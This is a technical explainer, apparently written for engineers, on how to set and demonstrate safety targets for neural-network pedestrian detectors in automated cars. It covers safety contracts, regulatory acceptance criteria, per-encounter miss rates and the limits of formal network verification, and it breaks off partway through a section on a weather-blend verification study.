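# Restricting inputs and adding run-time checks to bring a car's neural network within its safety target

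## Learned functions, safety contracts and residual uncertainty

Many cars use neural networks to find pedestrians, lane markings and other vehicles in camera images, and they brake or steer based on the result. These networks make mistakes, and nobody can prove that a realistic one will behave acceptably on every image. Engineers can reduce the risk by restricting the conditions in which the network may act, say to daylight and dry roads, and by adding checks elsewhere in the vehicle that catch its errors or limit the harm. Whether the vehicle is then safe enough depends on how many dangerous errors remain and how well engineers can estimate that number.

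### Training data in place of a specification

A learned function is a component whose behaviour comes from training on data. A typical example is a pedestrian detector, which takes a camera image as a grid of pixel values and outputs a list of boxes. Each box gives the position of a supposed person and has a score between 0 and 1. During training, an algorithm compares the network's boxes with boxes that people have drawn on thousands of images, and adjusts the network's weights until the two sets roughly agree. In the car, other software tracks the boxes from image to image, works out whether someone is in the vehicle's path, and if so triggers the brakes.

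A hypothetical low-speed urban vehicle has a camera-based pedestrian detector. Its safety depends on how the detector performs in each encounter, meaning one occasion on which it must find a pedestrian for the vehicle to brake in time. Missing a person in one image may be harmless if the detector finds them in the next, a fraction of a second later.

Testers check ordinary software against a written specification of which output should follow from each input. Nobody can write one that defines "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, point out that this is why learned functions are attractive, since the network infers the task from examples. The examples then have to serve as the specification. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, lists what a requirement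 such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves undefined: which characteristics make something a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the function must detect one, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate. The labelled images settle some of this implicitly. Where there are few relevant images, the network's behaviour is largely guesswork, and images tend to be scarce where they matter most. A child running into the road, for example, is rare and dangerous to stage for the camera.

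In the 2019 paper, Burton and colleagues trained a small network on CityPersons, a set of street scenes with labelled pedestrians, and looked for feature maps (intermediate outputs of the network) that responded to people's legs. They then masked the lower half of each detected pedestrian in a test set of 383 images. Ten feature maps that had been active for more than 80% of the unmasked pedestrians were active for 25% or fewer of the masked ones. The researchers had selected those ten for their sensitivity to legs, so the result does not measure how often the network would miss someone standing behind a parked car. It does show a dependence on legs that no requirement specified and that a count of misses would not have explained.

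### The contract

When nobody can specify the right output for every image, engineers can still state the properties that any output must have and the conditions under which it must have them. This approach comes from design by contract, a method for ordinary software that Meyer (1992) set out in *Applying "Design by Contract"*. Each routine has a precondition that the calling program must meet and a postcondition that the routine must then satisfy. For example, a courier who promises to deliver parcels of up to 5 kg within four hours has no obligation to a client who brings a heavier one.

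Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017), in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, recommended the same arrangement for learned functions, with guarantees in place of the postcondition and assumptions in place of the precondition. A detector might be guaranteed to locate persons from a distance X1, with a lateral accuracy X2, a rate of missed persons X3 and a rate of false alarms X4, where the values can vary with the vehicle's speed. The paper has three kinds of assumptions. The first kind concerns the operating profile, meaning which objects occur around the vehicle and how often. The second concerns the quality of the input, for instance that the camera's resolution is good enough to make out a person 100 m away. The third concerns the performance potential of the method, namely that a network of the chosen type, given suitable data and settings, can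 meet the requirement. A vehicle can monitor for a dirty lens or an unusual street scene while it drives, but it cannot check on board whether the developers chose the right kind of network, so that assumption can be supported only by evidence from development.

In symbols, the strict form of the contract is

for all i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here I is the set of all inputs the function could receive, and i is one of them. M is the trained model, so M(i) is its output for that input. A(i) means that the assumptions hold for i, and G(i, M(i)) means that the output has the guaranteed properties. The arrow is the logical "if … then", so the statement is true of every input for which A is false. For example, a detector that misses everyone in fog can still satisfy the contract if the assumptions exclude fog.

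No realistic network meets the strict form, and nobody could check all of I to find out. Burton and colleagues therefore also gave a weaker version in 2019, in which the guarantee only has to hold with a certain probability, and Burton later spelled out what that probability is:

P(G | A) = [sum of P_ODD(i) over all i where A and G both hold] ÷ [sum of P_ODD(i) over all i where A holds] ≥ AC

ODD stands for operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving function is designed to operate. P_ODD(i) is the probability of meeting input i there. The fraction is then the share of permitted inputs, weighted by how often they occur, on which the function does what it should. AC, from "acceptance criterion", is the lowest value of that share that counts as tolerable, and 1 − AC is accordingly the highest tolerable probability of failure. (Car makers have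 to set such a level under the standard ISO 21448.)

P_ODD is the difficult term because specifying it would require a complete account of everything that can appear in front of a car, and how often, and no such account exists. Developers instead use a measured failure rate, which is the number of test inputs that satisfy A but violate G divided by the number that satisfy A. This treats every test input as equally likely on the road. Burton states that the figure is only a proxy and that any measured rate is sensitive to the unknown mix of critical and harmless events.

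The choice of what counts as one input also matters. If i is a single image, the formula gives a miss rate per image, which isn't enough to determine the risk to a pedestrian because that risk also depends on whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. Burton's pedestrian example requires the function to detect each pedestrian within the critical range well enough, over any sequence of N images, to avoid a collision. The natural unit for the invented vehicle is likewise the encounter.

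### Two ways to close a gap

Suppose the hypothetical detector scores below AC in tests and more training no longer helps much. The two things left to change in the contract are A and G.

Strengthening A means adding an input restriction, for example that the detector may act only in daylight. Night scenes then drop out of both sums in the fraction. If the detector was worse at night than by day, the fraction rises, even though the network is unchanged. Otherwise the fraction doesn't rise, and the restriction only reduces the hours of service. Meyer observed that in software, a stronger precondition makes the supplier's job easier and the client's harder. The client in a program is the calling code, which can test a value before passing it on, but here the client is the rest of the car, which can't control when it gets dark. The car therefore needs a device that detects when the assumption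 no longer holds, and a safe response for when that happens.

How much hangs on that duty becomes clear from the way Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, divide the contract. They separate the claim that the guarantees hold when the assumptions do from a second claim about what happens when the assumptions fail, and join the two by the law of total probability:

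P(G) = P(A) · P(G | A) + P(not A) · P(G | not A)

A daylight restriction raises P(G | A), the probability that the contract's guarantee holds when its assumptions do. It also lowers P(A), the probability that the assumptions hold, because night scenes now violate them. If the vehicle keeps driving at night as before, the overall probability P(G) does not change. It improves only if the vehicle does something different when A is false. In Herd and colleagues' example, a classifier of traffic signs on a motorway, the first claim rests on a measured recall of 98% (recall is the share of real objects that a function finds). Their second claim is that run-time measures detect any violation of the assumptions and switch the function off.

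The other change is to weaken the guarantee G. A higher miss rate or a shorter detection range is acceptable if something outside the network catches the extra errors or makes them harmless. Burton gives the example of a vehicle that slows down in certain weather. It needs less distance to stop at lower speed, so the detector can find a pedestrian later and still be in time. A radar could also catch people the camera has missed. The speed limit helps only if the vehicle can detect the weather, and the radar helps only if a person reflects enough of its signal and the two sensors do not tend to fail on the same occasions. The added measure therefore needs its own contract, with these conditions as assumptions and catching the error in time as the guarantee. The detector's guarantee can be weakened only as far as this second contract covers the difference.

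Two components' contracts can be joined if the guarantees of the first satisfy the assumptions of the second, a rule that *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) summarises from older literature. *ScenicProver* (2025) applies the rule to automatic emergency braking, with separate contracts for perception, control and the actuator. The perception contract starts from the accuracy guaranteed by the makers of the radar and laser sensors. The control part uses a machine-checked proof about a filter that limits the throttle. From all these pieces, the method derives a probability that the car keeps its distance.

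A camera-based neural network has no such data sheet from its maker. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a substitute, the perception contract. For each true state of the vehicle, the contract gives a set of outputs the network might produce. The set must be wide enough to contain the network's actual outputs in at least some of the possible surroundings, and narrow enough for engineers to prove that the control loop stays safe whichever of those outputs it receives. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and for landing aircraft, where a few numbers describe the state. A crowded pavement is much harder to describe this way.

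Outside such work, much of A often goes unwritten, so nobody is told to monitor those assumptions. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of the assumptions behind guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems, found that safety guarantees come with assumptions about perception less often than claims about feasibility or performance do.

### Failure rate, confidence and the network's own score

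"Uncertainty" here can mean how often the function fails, how sure anyone is of that failure rate, or a number that the network itself outputs.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) treat the first two separately in *CUBICS*. They ran a current object detector on driving images from the BDD100K collection and counted each labelled person as found or missed. On clear days the detector found 2,758 people and missed 1,484, a miss rate of 35%. On rainy nights it missed 42%. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 and missed 17, or 77%. These rates count every labelled person in every image, however distant or hidden, so little can be inferred from them about encounters. They do show why P_ODD matters. The miss rate over all conditions together was 35%, but it would be higher for a vehicle that worked mostly on rainy nights.

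The clear-day figure is based on 4,242 people and the fog figure on 22. Herd and colleagues express this difference as an uncertainty value, 2 ÷ (n + 2) for n observations, which is 0.0005 for the clear days and 0.083 for the fog. The most extreme case in their data is a truck on a foggy night, which appeared only once and was missed by the detector. The raw recall is therefore zero, but their method gives an estimate of one third with an uncertainty of 0.67, so the true recall is essentially unknown. A failure rate that is high and well established calls for a better network or a restriction, whereas a poorly known one calls first for more tests. For fog at dawn or dusk, the researchers would accept either a restriction or more data. The restriction seems the safer choice until more data arrive, because even in this small sample, 17 misses in 22 is hard to reconcile with the performance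 on clear days.

The network gives each box a score. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 will contain a person. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, warn that the scores may not be well calibrated, partly because conditions on the road can differ from those in the training data. A network can be wrong even when the score is 0.99, and a pedestrian it misses altogether gets no box, so there is no score to indicate uncertainty.

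Engineers also sort uncertainty by its source. Rushby, in *Logic and Epistemology*, describes aleatoric uncertainty as "uncertainty in the world": even someone who knows exactly how biased a coin is cannot predict the number of heads in 100 throws. Epistemic uncertainty is "uncertainty about the world", such as not knowing the bias, and experiments can reduce it. Both occur inside the network, as sensor noise that more training data cannot remove (aleatoric) and gaps in what the network has learned (epistemic). Both also occur in the safety argument, where the failure rate corresponds to the coin's bias and doubt about that rate is epistemic.

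Herd and Burton object to judging safety by single numbers such as recall without considering the size of the test sample or the calibration of the model. In an example that Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety* takes from their work, a measured recall of 98% falls to a conservative estimate of 96%, and to about 95% once calibration is included. The estimated share of missed objects therefore rises from 2% to about 5%.

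The residual failure probability is the chance, per encounter or per hour, of a hazardous error that no measure catches. Residual uncertainty is broader and includes the possible difference between the estimated failure rate and the actual rate on the road, which Burton and Herd treat as a form of "assurance uncertainty", as well as doubts about the assumptions and reasoning behind the estimate. More test images will reduce the uncertainty that comes from small samples, but not the uncertainty about situations that nobody thought to put in the test set. Herd and colleagues concede that their own combined estimate does not account for such situations either.

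## Setting the target for residual failures

Engineers need a target to judge whether a failure rate is low enough, but no standard or regulation gives one for a pedestrian detector. ISO 26262 gives rates for faulty electronics, ISO 21448 describes how a manufacturer should arrive at a rate, and the newest UN regulation compares the whole vehicle with a human driver. The manufacturer has to derive the network's target from that vehicle-level comparison.

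### What the standards and regulations provide

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety. Engineers who follow it rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver or others could still prevent harm. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A, the lowest, to D. For a hazard at level D, the target for the electronics is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours. At levels B and C, the target is fewer than 10⁻⁷ per hour.

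Those rates apply only to random hardware faults, such as a transistor that wears out or a memory cell that flips. Engineers can estimate from component data how often these happen, and a fault in one car does not affect other cars. ISO 26262 has no rates for design mistakes, so developers must instead use methods of design, review and testing that become stricter as the level rises. A network can miss a pedestrian even when the processor carries out every calculation correctly, and every other car with the same weights is liable to miss the same person in the same scene.

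ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind, where a function works as built but is not good enough for the situation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises the procedure. Developers specify the function, analyse its hazards and set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. They then plan tests to show that the vehicle meets the criteria, and they keep monitoring it in service. An acceptance criterion for the vehicle could be a maximum number of injuries per hour. Developers can't put cars on the road and wait for injuries, so they derive from the criterion a validation target, which they can measure in testing. Reaching the target supports the claim that the vehicle meets the criterion.

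The standard leaves both values to the manufacturer. Putze and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, note that it allows criteria to be stated in words but strongly promotes numerical ones. (SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality", is the subject of ISO 21448.) ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components but doesn't set a failure rate either. Developers who use it derive the component's requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, partly by refining the set of inputs the component has to handle.

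The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles. It requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them, taking into account accident data, the performance of carefully driven manual vehicles and the state of the art. A footnote suggests an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. This covers the whole vehicle and all hazards together.

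The UN rules are newer and have no such footnote. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes shared technical rules for vehicles, voted for the first global regulations on automated driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the regulations apply to systems that let the driver stop watching the road in at least some situations, and to anything more automated. They don't cover ordinary driver assistance. The manufacturer of the hypothetical urban vehicle would have to comply wherever the rules are in force if the vehicle drives itself, but not if its detector only supports an attentive driver.

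The same requirements exist under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals, and it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to members on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it would be adopted and enter into force on the same day, around 30 January 2027. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada, and the forum established it on the day of the vote. According to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each country is then expected to begin taking it into national law, but may decline with a written explanation.

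The draft's general safety requirement was that the system perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers have to show this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and the rules do not prescribe fixed test procedures. Another clause reads "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause collisions". Taken literally, this forbids even one collision caused by a missed pedestrian, and no realistic network could guarantee that.

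### Choosing a tolerable risk

Putze and colleagues list four principles from ISO 21448 that manufacturers can use to choose the level. GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no worse overall than a comparable one already in use. A positive risk balance requires it to do less harm on the whole than the driving it replaces. MEM, minimum endogenous mortality, allows a new technology to add only a small fraction to the lowest natural death rate of any age group. Under ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", the manufacturer keeps reducing the risk, even after meeting a numerical target, until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

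The UN forum's standard of a competent and careful driver is stricter than average driving, because accident statistics include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is hard to establish how much stricter. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed guidance text under which manufacturers would explain how they determine that standard, with no single approach presumed better. They could compare the vehicle with a reference driver or judge its behaviour directly, and would have to select and process any data on real drivers appropriately.

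The US car industry's main association objected to this benchmark while the text was still a draft, although it supported ratification. In its comments to the US government, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) argued that the comparison has no objective measurement criteria, does not define the baseline and does not specify how anyone would demonstrate equivalence. It also objected to the clause on collisions, because sensors get obscured, other road users behave unpredictably and a vehicle needs some distance to stop. The first objection is justified for a network's target. Accident records include collisions but not the many occasions when a driver noticed a pedestrian in time, so they can't be used to calculate a miss rate per encounter for competent drivers. But the association's preferred test, the absence of unreasonable risk, doesn't contain a number either.

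Germany's ethics commission on automated driving backed a positive risk balance in 2017, concluding that licensing such systems is justifiable only if they promise to cause less harm than human drivers. The EU rules come close to this by defining unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users, that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. But an overall measure allows gains for one group to offset harm to another. A vehicle that saved three occupants for every additional pedestrian it killed would have a positive balance, yet pedestrians could reasonably object. A separate limit for harm to pedestrians prevents this trade-off.

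A fixed rate such as the Commission's 10⁻⁷ lets engineers start calculating at once. But the figure combines accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars across the EU, so a slow shuttle could stay below it and still be more dangerous than a person driving the same streets at the same speed. The Commission allows for this by calling the figure indicative and accepting other metrics, provided the manufacturer can show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar transport. Its latest amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), did not change the footnote. For automated valet parking, at no more than 30 km/h, the amendment requires the vehicle to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in or entering its path, so the Commission, too, has written a requirement with no tolerated rate.

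A manufacturer will usually need both a comparison with human driving, to justify the level of the target, and a rate that engineers can divide among the parts of the vehicle.

### From the vehicle to the encounter

Suppose the manufacturer of the hypothetical low-speed urban vehicle sets a limit of 10⁻⁵ hazardous misses per hour. A hazardous miss is an encounter in which the vehicle does not brake in time because it failed to detect a pedestrian, and no other measure in the vehicle compensates. The limit allows one such miss per 100,000 hours of driving, or one every 10 days across a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive 10 hours a day.

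The chain from the network to the harm is

deaths per hour = encounters per hour × hazardous misses per encounter × deaths per hazardous miss

The first two factors multiply to the rate of hazardous misses, so the invented limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour can be compared with the Commission's 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The two are compatible only if at most one hazardous miss in 100 kills someone. At that rate, these misses would use up the whole allowance for deaths, leaving nothing for cyclists, junctions or brake failures. If the manufacturer reserves nine tenths of the allowance for those, at most one miss in 1,000 may be fatal. Whether that is realistic depends on the speed at impact and how often people jump out of the way. A real manufacturer would need accident data to support it, but for the invented vehicle the limit of 10⁻⁵ is given.

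The next step is exposure. The invented vehicle has 2 encounters per hour on average, so

10⁻⁵ per hour ÷ 2 encounters per hour = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter

The vehicle may fail in at most one encounter in 200,000. The safety contract's acceptance level AC is therefore 0.999995, counting each encounter as one input. The detector may miss more often than this only if something else in the vehicle catches the extra misses.

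The allowed miss rate per encounter depends as much on the number of encounters as on the hourly limit on misses. If the vehicle worked around schools and had 20 encounters per hour, the same hourly limit would allow only 5 × 10⁻⁷ misses per encounter. The number of encounters also depends on how the vehicle drives, since one that slows down beside parked cars will have fewer. Engineers who take the number from a survey of human drivers therefore assume that the automated vehicle drives the way those people do.

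An average over all encounters can also hide a dangerous condition. Suppose 1% of the invented vehicle's encounters happen in heavy rain, and the vehicle fails in 4 × 10⁻⁴ of those and 10⁻⁶ of the rest. The average is 4.99 × 10⁻⁶, just inside the limit, although pedestrians are at 400 times the risk in heavy rain as in other weather. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers working to ISO 21448 break global acceptance criteria down into validation targets for each class of scenario, with required coverage and confidence bounds. The invented vehicle would fail to meet a separate target for heavy rain, and its engineers would have to improve the detector's performance in those conditions or stop the vehicle from driving in them.

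The EU rules also set requirements for single scenarios. In town, for example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. An authority can check these minimum abilities on a test track, but a few dozen successful runs are compatible with a failure rate thousands of times above 5 × 10⁻⁶, so these requirements can't replace a limit on the failure rate.

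### From the encounter to the image

A detector processes images one at a time, so its developers want a limit on errors per image. To set that limit, they need to know how many images the detector processes during an encounter and how its misses are distributed across them.

Under the EU rules, a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h with its passengers seated and belted must avoid a pedestrian who steps into its lane at least 0.94 seconds before the collision. The calculation allows 0.1 seconds for braking to begin and 0.3 seconds for it to reach its full strength of 6 m/s². The duty applies only if the pedestrian was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before stepping out. If the hypothetical vehicle's camera delivers 10 images a second, the detector has seven images of the person in those 0.72 seconds.

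Assume for now that one detection in the seven images is enough, so the vehicle fails only if the detector misses the person in all of them. If misses in successive images were independent, the detector could miss people in 17% of images and still meet the target, since 0.17⁷ is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. If the detector instead found a given person either in every image or in none, its miss rate per image could be no higher than 5 × 10⁻⁶, a limit about 35,000 times stricter.

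Real detectors fall between these two cases, probably far from independence, because two images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. A parked car that hides someone's legs in one image usually hides them in the next. A simple model of this uses two numbers: q, the share of images in which the detector misses the person, and r, the chance that it misses again after a miss. The chance of seven misses in a row is then q × r⁶. The table shows this chance at different values of r for a hypothetical detector with q fixed at 1%.

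| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Hazardous misses per encounter | Compared with the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10⁻¹⁴ | far below |
| 28% | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ | just below |
| 50% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 31 times too high |
| 90% | 5.3 × 10⁻³ | about 1,060 times too high |
| 100% | 10⁻² | 2,000 times too high |

All five detectors would have the same miss rate in a test that scores each image separately. In the last row, the vehicle has a hazardous miss every 50 hours on average. Halving the overall miss rate to 0.5% would halve each figure in the table, whereas lowering r from 50% to 28% would cut the risk to about a thirtieth. Burton's requirement over any sequence of N images is therefore much closer to what the vehicle needs than a per-image average.

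Even a limit on consecutive misses can be too simple, because tracking software commonly waits for several detections before it treats an object as real. If the invented vehicle's tracker needs three detections in a row, five consecutive misses are already enough for a failure, because only two images remain. A detector that found the person in every second image would also fail, even though it never missed twice in a row.

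Engineers need a list of the error patterns that are dangerous for their vehicle. In *The missing link*, Salay and colleagues (2021) base a safety case for perception on such "hazardous misperception patterns". Their template connects the argument for the whole driving system to the evidence about the perception component. An analysis of how the vehicle moves and reacts determines which patterns are hazardous, and measurements on the component then determine how often they occur. One benefit they name is stability when components change. If engineers replace the network with a new version, they can keep the analysis of the vehicle and repeat the measurements.

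Developers also need a target for false alarms, because a detector could meet the target for misses by reporting pedestrians everywhere. Braking hard when nobody is there can cause a rear-end collision. False alarms can happen at any time, not only during encounters with pedestrians, and a camera that takes 10 images a second produces 36,000 images an hour. If a single false detection were enough to trigger braking, a false alarm in one image out of a million would stop the invented vehicle unnecessarily about every 28 hours. Waiting for several detections before braking prevents most of these stops, but it also makes short runs of misses dangerous. Developers therefore have to set both targets and the tracker's rules together.

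### Common mistakes

The failure rates in ISO 26262 apply to hardware, such as the chip that runs the network, and not to the network's detection errors. If braking for pedestrians has level D, someone may still write the standard's rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour into the requirements for the network. For the invented vehicle, this would be 1,000 times stricter than the acceptance criterion, and testers would have no practical way to show that the network meets it. Mistaking the chip's failure rate for the network's is more dangerous. A supplier may report that the detector "meets 10⁻⁸ per hour" when the figure covers only the chip, which can achieve that rate while the network misses a third of the people in front of the car.

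Benchmark scores are no better as targets. Like the miss rates that Herd and colleagues measured on BDD100K, they usually cover every labelled person in every image, so engineers can't convert them into failures per encounter. The table shows that even a miss rate of 1% would not make a detector safe. Many benchmarks also report average precision, which combines misses and false alarms over a range of score thresholds. The vehicle operates at one particular threshold, and only the numbers of misses and false alarms at that threshold matter. Benchmarks are useful for choosing between two networks early in development, before anyone has encounter data.

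Finally, many targets lack a confidence level. Suppose the requirement for the invented vehicle is "at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ hazardous misses per encounter", and testers observe none in 1,000 encounters. On paper, the vehicle has passed. But a vehicle that fails in one encounter out of 1,000, which is 200 times too often, would pass the same test 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A usable validation target must state how confident the testers must be, for example that the rate is at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence, for encounters that represent the operational design domain. Showing this by testing alone takes hundreds of thousands of encounters.

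## Deciding which guarantees can be proved

With a proof, testers would not need those encounters, because a proof covers every input in a set, including inputs that nobody has recorded. Software tools can now prove some properties of neural networks, even very large ones. They cannot prove that the invented vehicle's detector misses at most one pedestrian in 200,000 encounters, and faster computers would not change that. Engineers can prove other guarantees for the same vehicle, and they do not have to estimate those from tests.

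### How a tool proves something about a network

A verification tool needs a trained network F, a set X of inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs. It then tries to show that

for all x ∈ X: F(x) ∈ S

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) states the problem this way, in the same form as the strict safety contract. The tool may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside S), or run out of time.

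Many networks consist of weighted sums and ReLUs (rectified linear units), functions that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For example, a toy network could have a single input x, a car's offset from the lane centre, between −1 m (left) and 1 m (right). It has two ReLUs, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and its output is y = a + b, the distance from the centre on either side. y must never exceed 1.5.

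An exact search checks each combination of ReLUs being on (positive input) or off, because within each combination the network is an ordinary linear formula. With a on and b off, y = x, which is at most 1. With a off and b on, y = −x, which is also at most 1. With both off, x must be 0, so y is 0 too. a and b can't both be on. The largest output is therefore 1, so the requirement holds. If the limit had been 0.9, the search would have returned x = 1 as a counterexample.

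The alternative is to pass bounds through the layers. If x lies between −1 and 1, then a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove y ≤ 1.5, although the requirement is true, because it allows a and b to both be 1, which no value of x can cause.

A tool can tighten the bound by cutting the input range in two. For x between −1 and 0, a is 0 and y is at most 1, and the other half gives the same result. The tool can also bound each ReLU by a straight line in x instead of a fixed number. Here a is never above (1 + x)/2 and b is never above (1 − x)/2, and the two lines add up to 1. The best current tools combine both methods. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that the calculated range can be wider than the true one but never narrower. A bound inside the limit therefore proves that the output stays within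 it, but a bound outside the limit may only mean that the calculation was too coarse.

### What the tools can handle

Two ReLUs give four on-off combinations, and n ReLUs give 2ⁿ. For 300 ReLUs that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that an exact search may have to consider every combination in the worst case. Katz and colleagues' *Reluplex* (2017) put off splitting a ReLU into its two cases for as long as possible. This let it handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could, though its worst case is still exponential. The tool can often skip most of the splits, because a ReLU has only one possible case if the tool's bounds show that its input is positive for all of X or negative for all of X. This happens more often when X is small.

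Katz and colleagues tried their method on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each of its networks has 300 ReLUs. Some of the original queries took days and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three entrants in the latest annual competition for verification tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The table gives some results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN.

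| Network and input set | Input values that vary | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, over ranges of flight states | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Safety certificates for controllers, over the whole bounded state space | 2 to 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Image generator joined to a distance estimator, up to 68 million parameters | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| Small object detector (YOLO), around sample images | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 |
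| Image classifier VGG16, 138 million parameters, around sample images | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, around sample images | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine whether the tool can prove a query about it. The tool proved every query about VGG16 but none of the 45 about the traffic-sign networks, which are roughly a hundredth as large. In 36 of those 45, it found a slight change to a test image that makes the network read a different sign, even though two of the three traffic-sign networks classify more than 95% of German test signs correctly.

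The YOLO network comes closest to a pedestrian detector. The property to prove is that, for every permitted change to the image, the network still detects the same object in at least one box with a high enough score. To make the proof feasible, the developers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one, trained it to withstand such changes, and used images of 52 by 52 pixels. That is about 2,700 pixels, while a car's camera can deliver a million or more.

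The size of the permitted image change matters just as much. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) tested two six-layer networks on dashcam footage, one for detecting objects and one for choosing the car's action, each about 97% accurate. It checked whether small changes to an image could make the networks' outputs violate common-sense driving rules that they had satisfied before the change. It verified 96.82% of the test inputs at the smallest of five sizes of change, 82.64% at the third, 6.21% at the fourth and none at the fifth.

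Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. The competition included classifiers trained this way for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Those trained to withstand changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 correctly classified 84% to 85% of unaltered photographs, while those trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels correctly classified only about 57%. A pedestrian detector that lost this much accuracy in becoming provable would miss more people than the one it replaced.

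The tools can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the tool in fourth place, and one for the winner. On 50 queries about adaptive cruise control, the winner proved 34 while two others reported counterexamples to 17, so at least one query received opposite answers. Rounding may explain this, because the rules accept a counterexample that falls short of a real violation by up to 10⁻⁴. Engineers who want to rely on a proof should therefore leave a margin in the requirement and run a second tool. The organisers' long-term goal is for every tool to output its proof, which would let a separate program check it.

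### No definition of a pedestrian in pixels

Even with unlimited computing time, a tool would need someone to describe the set X. This is easy for ACAS Xu, because five numbers describe how the two aircraft are placed and moving. For the detector, X would be the set of all images with a pedestrian in the vehicle's path, and nobody can write that set as conditions on pixel values.

This obstacle is separate from the amount of computing required. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Continental and other companies, lists "specifiability" and "verifiability" as different challenges. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction and concludes that existing methods do not deliver provable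 guarantees for safety-critical systems that use machine learning. The tools have become much faster since then, but faster tools do not remove this obstacle.

Researchers get around the missing definition by using sets they can describe. The most common is a ball around a sample image, which contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the sample's by more than a fixed amount. Another is the set of views from a slightly moved camera. In the competition's MetaRoom queries, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 such cases, but the movements were on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre. In the image-generator queries, a second network generates a road scene from the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. A proof covers every image the generator can produce, but engineers need separate evidence that these images resemble what the camera will see.

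Ghalan and colleagues chose a set closer to real weather. They worked in CARLA, a driving simulator, with small networks that steer a car directly from the camera image and have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. At each of many points along a road they rendered the same view twice, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun. The set consists of all blends of the two images:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

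Only the number s varies, so the bounds stay tight even for a large change in the picture. The tool split the range of s into 16 pieces and calculated how far each network's steering could differ from its steering in clear conditions. The researchers averaged this difference along the road and compared it with the constant steering error that would take the car out of its lane in 1.85 seconds.

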